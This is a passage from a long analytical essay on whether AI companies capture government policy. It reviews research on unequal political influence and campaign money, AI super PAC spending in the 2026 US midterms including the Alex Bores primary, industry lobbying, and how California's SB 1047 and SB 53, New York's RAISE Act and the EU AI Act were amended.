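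Gilens's real data show a similar pattern. On 723 proposals where support among the poor and the affluent differed by more than ten points, his method gave an effect of 0.02 for the poor and 0.46 for the affluent. When Enns accounted for the higher baseline chance of adoption for proposals that the affluent liked more, the effects became 0.33 for the poor and 0.31 for the affluent.

The table of invented proposals does not show that officials listen to both groups equally. Officials who cared only about the affluent would produce nearly the same table, because affluent support alone predicts a proposal's chances quite well. Enns found the same ambiguity in simulations, where his corrected analysis made the poor appear influential even when he had made policy depend on the affluent alone. He concludes that Gilens's data cannot show which income group the government follows. When he instead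 treated the public as a single group, its opinions and the positions of business groups both predicted policy, with no statistically significant difference between them.

In an online exchange with Enns, *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated to the desires ..."?* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman suggested that the better starting chance sounds much like the advantage Gilens had described. Enns doubts that it helps the affluent. In 1986, for example, 17% of them and 6% of the poor supported a $700 million cut to Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. A better chance of adoption for that cut went against the wishes of the five in six affluent people who opposed it. Enns suggests that such policies may have had a better chance because organised interests, the very rich or politicians themselves wanted them.

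Party control is another possible explanation. In *Which groups win policy under each party?*, Grossmann interviewed the political scientist Agustin Markarian about recent research on whose opinions prevail under Democratic and Republican administrations. Different groups get the policies they prefer under different parties, which suggests that a two-decade average can hide large swings.

### The missing billionaires

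The "economic elites" in these studies are far less wealthy than AI founders. A household at the 90th percentile had an income of about $146,000 in 2012 dollars. Enns notes that two public-school teachers in Bakersfield, California, could together earn enough to qualify. Each Anthropic founder holds shares worth about $20 billion.

Gilens and Page defended the 90th percentile as a stand-in for the truly wealthy. In a 2011 survey with 13 policy questions, the views of the top 2% of earners correlated at 0.91 with those of the top 10% and at 0.69 with those of the average respondent. They argued that an imperfect stand-in would lead them to underestimate the influence of the very rich. But people who agree on general political questions may have different interests in a narrow rule. A well-paid lawyer and a founder whose fortune is in AI shares could both favour lower taxes, yet only the founder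 would lose millions if the government delayed a model's release.

Gilens wrote in *Affluence & Influence* (2012) that the book was not about plutocrats or corporate titans, though he was sure that tycoons had inordinate influence. He and Page later wrote that much of the influence they had detected probably came from multimillionaires and billionaires. Enns and Gelman also expect influence to rise steeply towards the top of the income scale. All four may be right, but the survey data cannot test this. Measuring billionaires' influence would require surveys designed to reach them and records of what they asked government to do.

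### What European studies imply about the cause

Campaign donations are an obvious possible cause of unequal influence in the United States, and one way to check is to look at countries where private money matters less in elections. Lea Elsässer, Svenja Hense and Armin Schäfer compared public opinion with policy in Germany, and Wouter Schakel did so in the Netherlands. Both studies found that policy followed the preferences of better-off citizens more closely. If these findings are right, influence can be unequal even without large donations. Other causes could include lower turnout among poorer citizens, or politicians who share the outlook of the affluent because they are affluent themselves. Limits on donations would then remove only part of the problem.

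The dispute over methods extends to the European evidence. Enns names Schakel's work among the studies that rely on gaps between groups' preferences, so Simpson's paradox could affect it too. He also cites research finding that policy sometimes matches the preferences of middle-income or even poor citizens more closely, depending on the place, the issue and the party in power. The European results therefore count against the theory that campaign money explains everything, but they do not establish an alternative explanation.

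### Why blocking a rule is easier than passing one

Studies of lobbying avoid some of these difficulties because they compare the sides in an actual dispute rather than income groups with similar opinions. In a study published in 2009, Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues followed 98 issues on which interest groups were active in Washington and measured each side's resources, including donations, lobbying budgets and membership. According to Gilens and Page, Baumgartner's team found only a modest tendency for the better-resourced side to win. One reason may be that large coalitions often contain both rich and poor organisations, so the money is not all on one side.

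People are more likely to get the policy they prefer when they want the law to stay as it is. Gilens and Page found that even when 80% of the public wanted a change, it happened only about 43% of the time. Interest groups often help keep the law as it is. Of the 1,357 proposals on which at least one group took a position, most groups opposed the change in 55% of cases and favoured it in 36%.

In AI policy, congressional inertia favours capture that weakens regulation over capture that creates barriers to entry. A developer that wants to avoid a new federal testing law only has to help block it, whereas one that wants a law to burden its rivals must get it through Congress. But once a state such as California has passed a law, inertia works against companies that want federal preemption, because they need Congress to act. Inertia in Congress also does little to restrain officials who use existing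 powers to control model releases.

### When the public isn't watching

Gilens's data leave out most of what lobbyists work on. A polling company asks about a policy only if it thinks the public might care, so the 1,779 proposals are mostly prominent ones. According to an essay on interest groups in Boston Review, nearly 14,000 organisations took part in national politics in 2006, most of them on narrow issues that will never appear in an opinion survey. Sinclair writes in *Preferences Are Overrated* that most scholars of Congress would probably agree that business has the greatest influence on such issues, because the public never hears about them.

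The political scientist Pepper Culpepper developed this argument in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), a study of the rules on corporate takeovers in several countries. When voters pay little attention, politicians have little to gain from mastering a technical subject and tend to defer to managers, who know it well and care a great deal about the result. When an issue is prominent, an official who gives an industry what it wants risks losing votes, and the industry's expertise counts for less.

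AI regulation attracts public attention, but its details are technical. Suppose Congress debates a bill that requires outside testing of any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Newspapers report on the bill, voters have opinions about it, and politicians have to defend their positions. Then an amendment counts only the computing power used in the final stage of training, which puts several of the largest models below the threshold. Few voters would hear about the amendment or understand it, but a developer's lawyers would immediately see that it could exempt the company's models from testing, even if the company had lost the public argument over the bill.

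An average effect over 1,779 issues could not predict either result. The debate over the bill might resemble the prominent disputes in Gilens's data, where the public often gets its way, even if only by coincidence. The amendment is the kind of issue that the data leave out. A newspaper story about the amendment, or an accident involving a model that went untested, could shift public attention from the bill to the amendment and make the definition of computing power a political issue for the first time.

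Surveys would not help much in deciding whether the amendment amounted to capture. As Sinclair points out, researchers cannot compare public preferences with what policymakers do when most people have no opinion on a matter, even if the public has serious interests at stake. Researchers would instead have to find out whether the excluded models were dangerous enough to need testing, and how the new definition got into the bill.

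## Campaign money and the 2026 US elections

AI companies, executives and investors spent heavily on the US midterm elections of November 2026. This spending could influence AI policy by helping friendly candidates win, by giving donors access to whoever holds office, or by making legislators afraid to propose rules the industry dislikes. Researchers can look for effects on candidates' success in election results and for donors' access in officials' diaries. Fear is harder to observe, because the industry has no reason to spend anything when a legislator quietly drops a bill.

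### Helping candidates win

Donors prefer candidates who already look likely to win, so a link between money and victory doesn't prove that the money helped. Battaglini, Leone Sciabolazza and colleagues (2024), in *Unobserved Contributions and Political Influence*, avoided this problem by studying what happened when big donors died. They took the 1,000 largest donors in each House election cycle from 2008 to 2018 and recorded 278 deaths. Losing a top donor cut a candidate's chance of winning later elections by about 2.8 percentage points on average, and by more in close races.

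The size of the donor's recorded gifts did not explain the loss. The loss was larger when the donor was prominent, and other donors changed their giving after the death, which suggests that a big donor also brings contacts and other people's money. While the donor was alive, about half of the legislators sponsored bills with provisions relevant to a company the donor owned. After the death, roughly three quarters of that group stopped, though some would probably have moved on to other subjects anyway.

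A company benefits from helping a candidate win only if the winner then does something for it. Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Jörg Spenkuch (2020) looked for such benefits in share prices, and they summarise the results in a research brief for the Cato Institute. They gathered data on nearly 19,000 elections and nearly 3,000 companies, then focused on very close races in which a company had given to only one candidate. Luck largely decides such races, so if winners did favours for their donors, a company's shares should do better after its candidate narrowly won than after its candidate narrowly lost.

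According to Kellogg Insight's *When Corporations Donate to Candidates, Are They Buying Influence?* (2017), a favoured candidate's victory raised the corporate donor's share price by an average of 0.05%, which could easily be chance. The researchers also tracked betting odds in 119 Senate races and again found no significant relationship.

This is good evidence against large returns on ordinary corporate donations, but AI political spending in 2026 was unusual. The median company in the data was worth about $1 billion and gave $3,750 per election cycle. The study could rule out only average benefits above 0.3% of a company's value. For a developer worth $1.2 trillion, 0.3% is $3.6 billion, so a benefit too small for the study to detect could still repay enormous political spending. Spenkuch also points out that studying close races leaves out powerful committee chairs in safe seats, whose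 favours may be worth more.

### Getting a hearing

The best evidence on access comes from an experiment in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016). The researchers worked with CREDO Action, a liberal group that wanted Congress to ban a chemical. In the summer of 2013, the group emailed 191 House offices, all of one party, and asked each to meet about a dozen of its local members. All of these members had donated to political campaigns, but only the emails to 64 randomly chosen offices called them donors. The emails to the other 127 called them constituents.

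| Who met the group | Offices told "constituents" | Offices told "donors" |
|---|---|---|
| The member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| The member or the chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Any senior official | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

Donors were only slightly more likely to get a meeting, but they were more than three times as likely to meet a senior official. That gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The emails did not say that anyone had given to the legislator, so the effect did not depend on repaying a past gift. Offices may have hoped for future donations, or read the word "donors" as a sign that the group took the issue seriously.

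The experiment can't show whether these meetings changed policy. Only nine legislators co-sponsored the bill during the study, in equal proportions across the two groups, and Congress never voted on it. Still, a meeting with a chief of staff is a good opportunity to argue about a technical definition that few voters will hear about.

Gifts to a presidential inauguration are a clearer case of paying for goodwill, because the election is already over. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) describes how AI companies joined other industries in rushing to give millions of dollars to Donald Trump after his victory in November 2024, when he had abandoned the customary limits on inaugural donations. The Center, which wants stricter limits on political money, argues that the AI industry's spending on the new administration clearly gave it influence over policy.

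That would require evidence that the administration would have acted differently without the gifts. Spenkuch raised the same problem after Trump approved the Keystone XL oil pipeline in 2017. The energy sector had given nearly $1 million to his campaign, but Trump had supported the sector from the start. Companies may also give because they fear a president who can hurt them. The gifts would then be a sign of political control rather than capture.

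### Threats that cost nothing

Chamon and Kaplan (2013), in *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions*, argue that threats help explain why companies spend so little on politics. Suppose an interest group gives $2,000 to the stronger candidate and threatens to give her opponent $10,000 if she withholds her support. Refusing would cost her the $2,000 and give her opponent $10,000. In their model, the group therefore has as much influence over her as a $12,000 donation would buy, though only $2,000 appears in the records.

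The model predicts that narrow interest groups will give to only one side in a race and mainly to candidates who are sure to win. Chamon and Kaplan found both patterns in House elections from 1984 to 1990. That doesn't prove anyone made a threat, since a group seeking access would also favour sure winners. But the share-price test that Fowler and colleagues used could miss threats. If a company has frightened both candidates into supporting it, its share price should not move when either one wins.

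Legal limits on donations also limit threats, because a group can't credibly threaten to give a politician's opponent more than the law allows. In 2010 the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision, and a lower-court ruling that followed, allowed unlimited spending by groups that act independently of candidates. Twenty-three states had to drop bans on such spending by companies, and in some cases by unions too.

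Gilens, Patterson and Haines (2021), in *Campaign Finance Regulations and Public Policy*, compared these states with combinations of other states that had followed similar trends before the ruling. They estimate that the ruling lowered the top corporate tax rate by about 4%, and by about 8% in states that had banned only corporate spending. Rules on civil lawsuits also shifted in companies' favour, while laws on abortion and gun control showed no significant change. Independent spending by companies and unions was still only about a fifth of what candidates raised, so Gilens and colleagues suggest that officials may respond to what companies could spend if their interests were threatened.

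Another study of the same ruling, a Cato Institute brief, concludes that the ruling had no effect on tax policy. The two studies' results are closer than their conclusions suggest. The brief estimates that corporate tax rates ended up 5% lower on average, but it reports no effect on income or sales taxes, tax credits or tax breaks for individual companies. Even if corporate tax rates did fall, fear may not have been the cause. Other researchers have found that Republicans won more state seats after the ruling, which could also explain the fall.

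### Two networks and their model

The cryptocurrency industry had already tried to make its threats believable. Its main super PAC, Fairshake, spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method, in which a single industry builds up a huge fund, punishes candidates who favour stricter rules and supports allies in both parties. Fairshake publicly took credit when Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio lost his seat in 2024.

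Leading the Future brought this method to AI in August 2025, with around $100 million. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna. The group wants light regulation under a single national rulebook that would override state laws. Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026) report in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* that the group says it supports AI regulation but thinks Congress should take the lead. They also describe Brockman and Andreessen as major donors to Trump.

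Public First started a few months later to counter Leading the Future and says it supports tighter regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million. Anthropic has given millions to a nonprofit associated with the network, on the condition that the money isn't spent on elections. Both networks have separate arms for supporting Democrats and Republicans.

Campaign Legal Center counts more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and to groups that don't disclose their donors. Some of the spending is hard to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) cites Sledge's finding that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which a watchdog says violates federal disclosure rules.

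### The race against Alex Bores

The networks' biggest fight was over Jerry Nadler's open House seat in Manhattan, in New York's 12th Congressional District. Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member, ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary. He had co-written the RAISE Act, which set safety requirements for frontier developers. He had trained as a computer engineer and worked for the data company Palantir, which he said he left over its work on immigration enforcement.

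Leading the Future paid for advertisements against Bores through a subsidiary. He warned that the campaign would deter other state lawmakers and members of Congress from trying to regulate AI. Groups with funding from Anthropic then defended him, and Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire who had invested in Anthropic, pledged another $3.5 million. On 23 June, Bores came second in the crowded primary to his fellow assemblyman Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

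Reports of how much the networks spent differ by millions of dollars. Stan (2026) gives the fullest later breakdown in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. The highest total, $27 million, is in the headline of a Greek article from hashmag.gr, *Ο πόλεμος μεσολάβησης των 27 εκατομμυρίων δολαρίων για τον Άλεξ Μπόρες* (2026), which calls the contest a draw.

| Source | Against Bores | For Bores | Total |
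|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues, 17 June | $7.6 million | more than $10 million | more than $17.6 million |
| Sledge, 29 October | not separated | not separated | $21.3 million |
| Stan, 5 November | more than $8.1 million | about $15 million | about $23 million |
| hashmag.gr, 24 June | not separated | not separated | $27 million |

Timing explains much of the gap, since the lowest figures date from six days before the vote. Sledge's total covers only the two networks. Adding Larsen's pledge to Stan's figures gives $26.6 million, which may explain the highest total. In every breakdown, more money supported Bores than opposed him.

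It is therefore hard to attribute his defeat to Leading the Future's money. Attack advertisements may hurt a candidate more than supportive ones help, and he might have won if neither network had spent anything. But he faced strong competition, and we can't know how the race would have gone without the spending. His defeat also did not put an opponent of AI regulation in the seat.

### The retreat and the November results

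The networks became much more cautious after the primaries. They had spent $50.7 million on primaries, 42% of it on Bores, but by late October had put only $8.5 million into the general election, according to Sledge's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (The Intercept, 2026). Just 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, although Leading the Future's network still reported $34 million in cash. Observers told Sledge that the industry had realised how unpopular AI had become.

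Some donors were losing interest too. Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, reported on 1 October that Brockman had told OpenAI staff he had no plans to give Leading the Future a second $25 million and had called the matter "so much of a distraction". A few days later, Charles (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively*, reported Sam Altman's admission that the industry's political spending wasn't working. Altman said this a month before the election, so he was judging the campaign so far, not the results.

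The largest sum spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million in support of Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures.

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to technology writer Molly White's tracker. Sledge's $50.7 million figure for primaries comes from a separate count of the two main networks, so subtracting it from the total doesn't give exact general-election spending. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and had just over $20 million left at the end.

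Fairshake also did poorly. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that its candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, and 10 of the 18 that were in real doubt. A spokesman claimed victory in 86 of the 93 races Fairshake entered, but most of these were races its candidates were expected to win. It spent about half of its $154.5 million backing losing candidates. The crypto industry spent $64 million to keep Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate, but he won.

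### What the losses can and cannot tell

One explanation is that money failed because the public had turned against AI. The ballot measures support this, as does a Gallup poll cited by Campaign Legal Center, in which 70% of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area. The candidates' results are weaker evidence, because in the closest races most Republicans lost whether Leading the Future or Public First supported them. If voters had been choosing on AI policy, candidates backed by Public First, which wants stricter rules, should have done better. The pattern looks more like a swing against the Republican Party.

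Losses in close races are also weak evidence about whether the money spent on safe seats worked. Sledge suggested on The Intercept's podcast that the aim there may be to gain a few friends in Congress, since a few members can be enough to stop a bill. If so, the spending was meant to buy goodwill and access, and it could succeed without changing any election result. Chamon and Kaplan's model also predicts that an industry group will favour sure winners.

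Deterrence is even harder to judge from results. Suppose 50 legislators each see a 10% chance that sponsoring an AI bill will bring an $8 million campaign against them. The industry should expect to spend about $40 million if all 50 sponsor bills. If they all back down, it spends nothing, and its influence doesn't appear in election records.

A threat loses force when people see it fail. White argues that much of the crypto super PACs' leverage in Congress came from lawmakers' fear of their dominance, which has now shrunk considerably. Bores later said that the spending had helped to "elevate the issue of AI", which a group hoping for quiet would not want. Yet the crypto super PACs did better in competitive primaries, where $30.8 million of the $48.5 million they spent backed winners. Leading the Future has $20 million left, enough for two more campaigns like the one against Bores, and its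 donors could easily add more.

Researchers could look for signs that campaign spending deters legislators by comparing those who face competitive primaries with those who face none. They could check whether the first group sponsored fewer AI bills after June 2026 or removed the provisions that developers disliked most. A drop in both groups would point to another cause, such as a new federal policy.

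### Money on the side of regulation

Public First presents itself as a counterweight, and called the November results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Its claim to be a counterweight has some merit. In Chamon and Kaplan's example, a threat to give an opponent $10,000 is much weaker if another group will give the threatened candidate $10,000 to defend herself. A legislator who watched Public First spend about $15 million on Bores may be less afraid to write an AI law than one who saw only the attacks.

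But the defence also makes legislators dependent on its funders. A legislator who needs millions of dollars from groups backed by Anthropic has a reason to find out what Anthropic wants. In Kalla and Broockman's experiment, the donors who got better access were asking for a stricter rule, so donors who favour regulation can gain access too.

Anthropic's condition that its gift not be spent on elections only partly addresses this concern. If the gift pays for policy education that the network would otherwise have funded with other donors' money, that money becomes available for campaigns. The condition also doesn't cover personal gifts from Anthropic's executives and investors.

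Leading the Future's explanation deserves the same scrutiny. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, reports that companies seeking a single national framework argue that 50 sets of state rules would slow development and give China an advantage. A national law could cut duplication and still protect the public. One test of this argument is whether the network backs a federal law with safeguards as strong as those in the state laws it would replace. If the network opposes those safeguards in Congress too, it objects to the rules themselves rather than to having 50 versions of them.

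For Public First, the corresponding question is whether the rules it supports would burden smaller developers more than safety requires. Either group's spending on candidates is capture only if it leads to a harmful policy, and Congress had not passed the national rulebook that Leading the Future wants.

The two networks can offset each other only where their donors disagree. OpenAI and Anthropic both need vast amounts of computing power, so a candidate who wanted to stop data centre construction, as most voters did in those 40 ballot measures, would have little reason to expect help from either network.

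## Lobbying over AI laws and rules

Lobbyists put a company's case directly to legislators and officials, and can ask for changes as narrow as a single clause. Since 2023 they have lobbied on AI laws in Brussels, California, New York and Washington. Studies of older industries give some idea of what lobbying can achieve, although their most quoted figures need careful reading.

### What lobbying has bought in other industries

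In *Lobbying and Taxes* (2009), Brian Richter, Krislert Samphantharak and Jeffrey Timmons compared American companies' lobbying reports with their tax payments. Companies that spent more on lobbying in one year paid a lower share of their income in tax the next year. The estimated saving was $6 to $20 for each extra dollar of lobbying.

Karam Kang found a smaller return in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (2016), which covered all federal energy legislation in the 2007–2008 Congress. Lobbying barely changed a proposal's chance of becoming law, but the average return exceeded 130% because so much money depended on the outcome. Suppose a company spends $1 million opposing a rule that would cost it $2.3 billion. If this lowers the rule's chance of adoption by a tenth of a percentage point, the company saves an expected $2.3 million, a return of 130%.

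Estimated returns can also be wrong. A company that plans to use a large tax break may hire lobbyists to protect it, when its tax bill would have fallen anyway. Other estimates include only successful campaigns. Raquel Alexander, Stephen Mazza and Susan Scholz calculated that companies gained about $220 for every dollar they spent on a successful campaign for a 2004 tax holiday on foreign profits. If 100 campaigns cost $1 million each and only one wins a benefit of $220 million, the winner gets back $220 per dollar, but the group as a whole gets back $2.20. Official lobbying reports also leave out advertising, donations and grants to think tanks, so a victory usually costs more than the reports show.

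Companies lobby agencies as well as legislatures. When an American agency proposes a rule, it must invite public comments and consider them before issuing the final version. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee analysed almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 rules. Final rules tended to shift towards what business commenters wanted, and other commenters had no comparable influence. This shift was larger when businesses supplied a larger share of the comments.

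Later research complicates this result. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 854 federal rules in which about two thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups, perhaps to protect the rule in court. A company may therefore be cited throughout the explanation of a final rule without having changed the rule itself.

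### Who brings evidence to AI regulators

Tran and colleagues looked for a less direct form of influence, in which companies overwhelm officials with technical material that nobody else can match. They collected comments from 40 federal consultations on AI, run by 10 agencies, and used language models to extract the sources that each comment cited. They had 2,664 comments left after removing very short submissions, mass mailings and files they could not process.

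In these consultations, businesses cited less evidence than other groups in comments of the same length, while universities, governments and civil society organisations cited more research and legal sources. Commenters in every group often cited their own work, though a small number of organisations produced over half of these self-citations. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone let industry capture the information regulators receive.

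This is reassuring about only one channel of influence. The study counted citations and did not test whether any comment changed a decision. It also excluded reports that commenters had attached as supplements, so it may have missed some evidence from every group. A developer's most persuasive evidence may be a private test result, which has no publication to cite and which officials may hear about in a meeting. Many of the consultations were requests for information that led to guidance or reports, so companies had less reason to work hard on them than they would on a binding rule.

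### What AI companies spend

The Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. They had spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. Meta spent $5.9 million that quarter, the most of any big technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*).

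Two counts of the companies' lobbying spending both show rapid growth but differ on the total. The oversight group's growth rate implies that the three companies spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) gives figures for the same quarter that total only $4.4 million: $1.97 million for Anthropic, $1.25 million for Nvidia and $1.2 million for OpenAI. One count may include filings by outside lobbying firms that the other leaves out.

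Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) counted 307 lobbyists working for Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI in the first quarter, more than one for every two members of Congress. Issue One campaigns for tighter control of technology companies, but it took the count from official filings.

These sums are tiny compared with the companies' value. They also include lobbying on subjects such as copyright, cloud computing and defence contracts, but exclude lobbying in state capitals and Brussels, where legislators have passed most of the binding AI rules.

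The $37 million total also hides disagreements among the companies, since part of it paid for lobbying on both sides of the debate over chip sales to China. Nvidia fought proposals in Congress to restrict those sales. The restrictions could have cost it as much as $50 billion in sales over a year, according to *Nvidia Comes Out Swinging as Congress Weighs Limits on China*. Anthropic's Dario Amodei lobbied for tighter limits. Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* (2026) describes him meeting Senator Elizabeth Warren on the day she announced plans for a bill to ban some sales.

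### California: a veto and a milder law

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing power. It would have made developers take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. A year later he signed SB 53, which addresses similar dangers mainly by requiring disclosure.

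| Clause | SB 1047 as passed, 2024 (vetoed) | SB 53 as signed, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | No release if there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Developer publishes its own safety framework and follows it |
| Emergency shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | No requirement |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | No requirement |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
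| Largest penalties | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |

Industry had weakened SB 1047 before it reached Newsom. Anthropic offered to support the bill if legislators changed it. The company asked them to remove a proposed agency for frontier models and to stop the state from suing developers over poor safety practices before any disaster had happened. In August 2024 legislators largely accepted both requests, though they kept a smaller supervisory board and let the attorney general seek court orders against imminent threats. They also dropped a clause that would have exposed developers to perjury charges for false safety statements. Amodei then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it, and OpenAI argued that Congress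 should regulate frontier models instead. Elon Musk, who owned the developer xAI, supported it.

Industry therefore clearly influenced the amendments, but it is harder to say whether they harmed the public. If a state can sue only after a disaster, developers have less reason to be careful beforehand, especially if the damage could exceed what any company can pay. But if the state could sue earlier, officials who had never supervised frontier models might have punished sensible practices. Anthropic's role also shows that a company can support a law while weakening it.

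Newsom gave a different reason for the veto, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could create a false sense of security because smaller models might be just as dangerous. Yet SB 53 also targets the largest models. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts its main duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. His objection therefore can't fully explain why he vetoed the earlier bill but signed SB 53.

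Lobbying may not explain Newsom's veto of SB 1047. Prominent academics, start-ups and Democratic members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, also opposed the bill. Newsom may have feared for the state's economy without any company persuading him. To show capture, a critic would need evidence that he would have signed the bill if the large developers had stayed out of the debate.

The removal of outside audits from SB 53 is a better candidate for capture. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to advise on frontier AI, and their 2025 report supported independent verification of developers' safety claims. A draft of SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, but legislators removed this requirement before the final vote. A critic could reasonably use the experts' advice to define the public interest, and the removal saved large developers money and spared them scrutiny. The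 critic would still have to show whose objection led to the removal. Legislators might have thought that there were too few qualified auditors, or that Newsom would veto a more demanding bill.

SB 53 also divided the industry. Anthropic endorsed it shortly before it passed. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had joined certain federal or European arrangements. The final law partly reflects this request by letting the state accept suitable federal standards for incident reports. Several trade groups opposed the whole bill. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* describes Newsom's signature as ending a years-long lobbying battle, after which the law immediately became a target in Washington.

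### New York: a ban on dangerous releases disappears

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with stronger duties than California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53.

| Clause | As passed, June 2025 | As agreed with Hochul, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | More than $100 million spent on computing power for training | Annual revenue above $500 million |
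| Dangerous models | No release if there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Ban removed |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 72 hours |
| Largest penalties | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Supervision | Attorney general | Attorney general and a new office in the state's financial regulator |

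Companies wanted several of these changes. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, complained in June 2025 that the bill was too broad and could bring multimillion-dollar fines for minor technical breaches. The investors behind Leading the Future opposed the bill more strongly and later spent millions against Bores, its co-author. After the amendments, OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the law, though they still wanted federal rules.

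Removing the RAISE Act's ban on dangerous releases matters more than lowering its fines. A developer worth a trillion dollars could easily afford either $3 million or $30 million if breaking the law let it release a profitable model several months earlier. Without the ban, a company can publish an honest account of a large risk, follow a weak plan for managing it and release the model without breaking the Act.

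Hochul had her own reasons to copy California. Matching laws reduce duplicated paperwork, and the Trump administration was threatening states whose AI rules it considered too heavy. The final law is also stricter than SB 53 on incident reporting, normally giving developers 72 hours to report a serious incident instead of 15 days. If companies had dictated the text, they probably would not have kept the shorter deadline or added a new supervisory office. They may still have got the release ban removed. Drafts and correspondence from the governor's office could show whether her staff removed it to match California's law or because developers objected.

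### The European Union: binding duties and a softer code

The European Commission's first proposal for the AI Act, in 2021, had no separate duties for general-purpose models. After ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament voted in 2023 to make developers of these models assess and reduce risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy. France, Germany and Italy objected that November. They wanted companies to follow codes of conduct, at first without penalties. This suited the developers Mistral, from France, and Aleph Alpha, from Germany, which had both lobbied against strict rules for the models themselves.

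The companies lost the main argument. The final act requires all developers of general-purpose models to document them, with some exemptions for open-source releases. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them, protect them from theft, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover and can require them to withdraw a model.

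A code of practice then turned these duties into detailed steps. Independent experts drafted it after consulting developers, academics and civil society groups. Birhane and colleagues report that the code became weaker at each stage until protections for human rights were optional. Early drafts, for example, listed large-scale discrimination among the risks that every developer of a powerful model had to assess. Later drafts moved it to a list of risks that companies only had to consider. The final code calls for outside evaluation of the most powerful models but allows exceptions, such as when a developer can't find a suitable evaluator.

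Making the risk of discrimination optional to assess plausibly harmed the public, since a widely used model can treat millions of people unfairly. Birhane and colleagues' evidence for industry influence is mainly that companies took part in the drafting and the text moved toward their positions. But the act defines systemic risk partly by capabilities specific to the most powerful models, and the drafters may have concluded that discrimination by ordinary models did not fit that definition. Comparing the written comments with successive drafts would help show whether the change came from lobbying or from this legal reasoning.

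OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code in 2025. Meta refused, arguing that the code went beyond the act, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but the act's legal duties still apply to companies that refuse.

In July 2025 the heads of dozens of European companies, including Mistral and Airbus, asked for a two-year pause in the EU AI Act's main rules. The duties for general-purpose models began on schedule the next month. But in November the European Commission proposed a "simplification" package that would delay other parts of the act. Rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit decisions, would be delayed until as late as December 2027, and rules for AI inside some regulated products until August 2028.

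Birhane and colleagues cite reports that the Commission uncritically adopted industry's call for simplification. The delay matched part of what companies had requested. The Commission said it was needed because technical standards were late, leaving companies unsure how to comply. If that was the real obstacle, a short delay might improve compliance. One way to test this explanation is to check whether the proposed delays were longer than the standards required. The package changed much less for frontier developers, whose main duties to test models and manage systemic risks stayed largely intact.

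### Attempts to override state laws

The technology industry suffered its largest defeats in Congress. Between May 2025 and December 2026, its allies tried several ways to preempt state AI laws, but none of their proposals became law.

| Attempt | Effect on state laws | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Budget bill, May–July 2025 | Ten-year ban on enforcing most AI laws, later cut to five years | House passed it; Senate removed it |
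| Defence bill, November–December 2025 | Would override most AI laws | Negotiators left it out |
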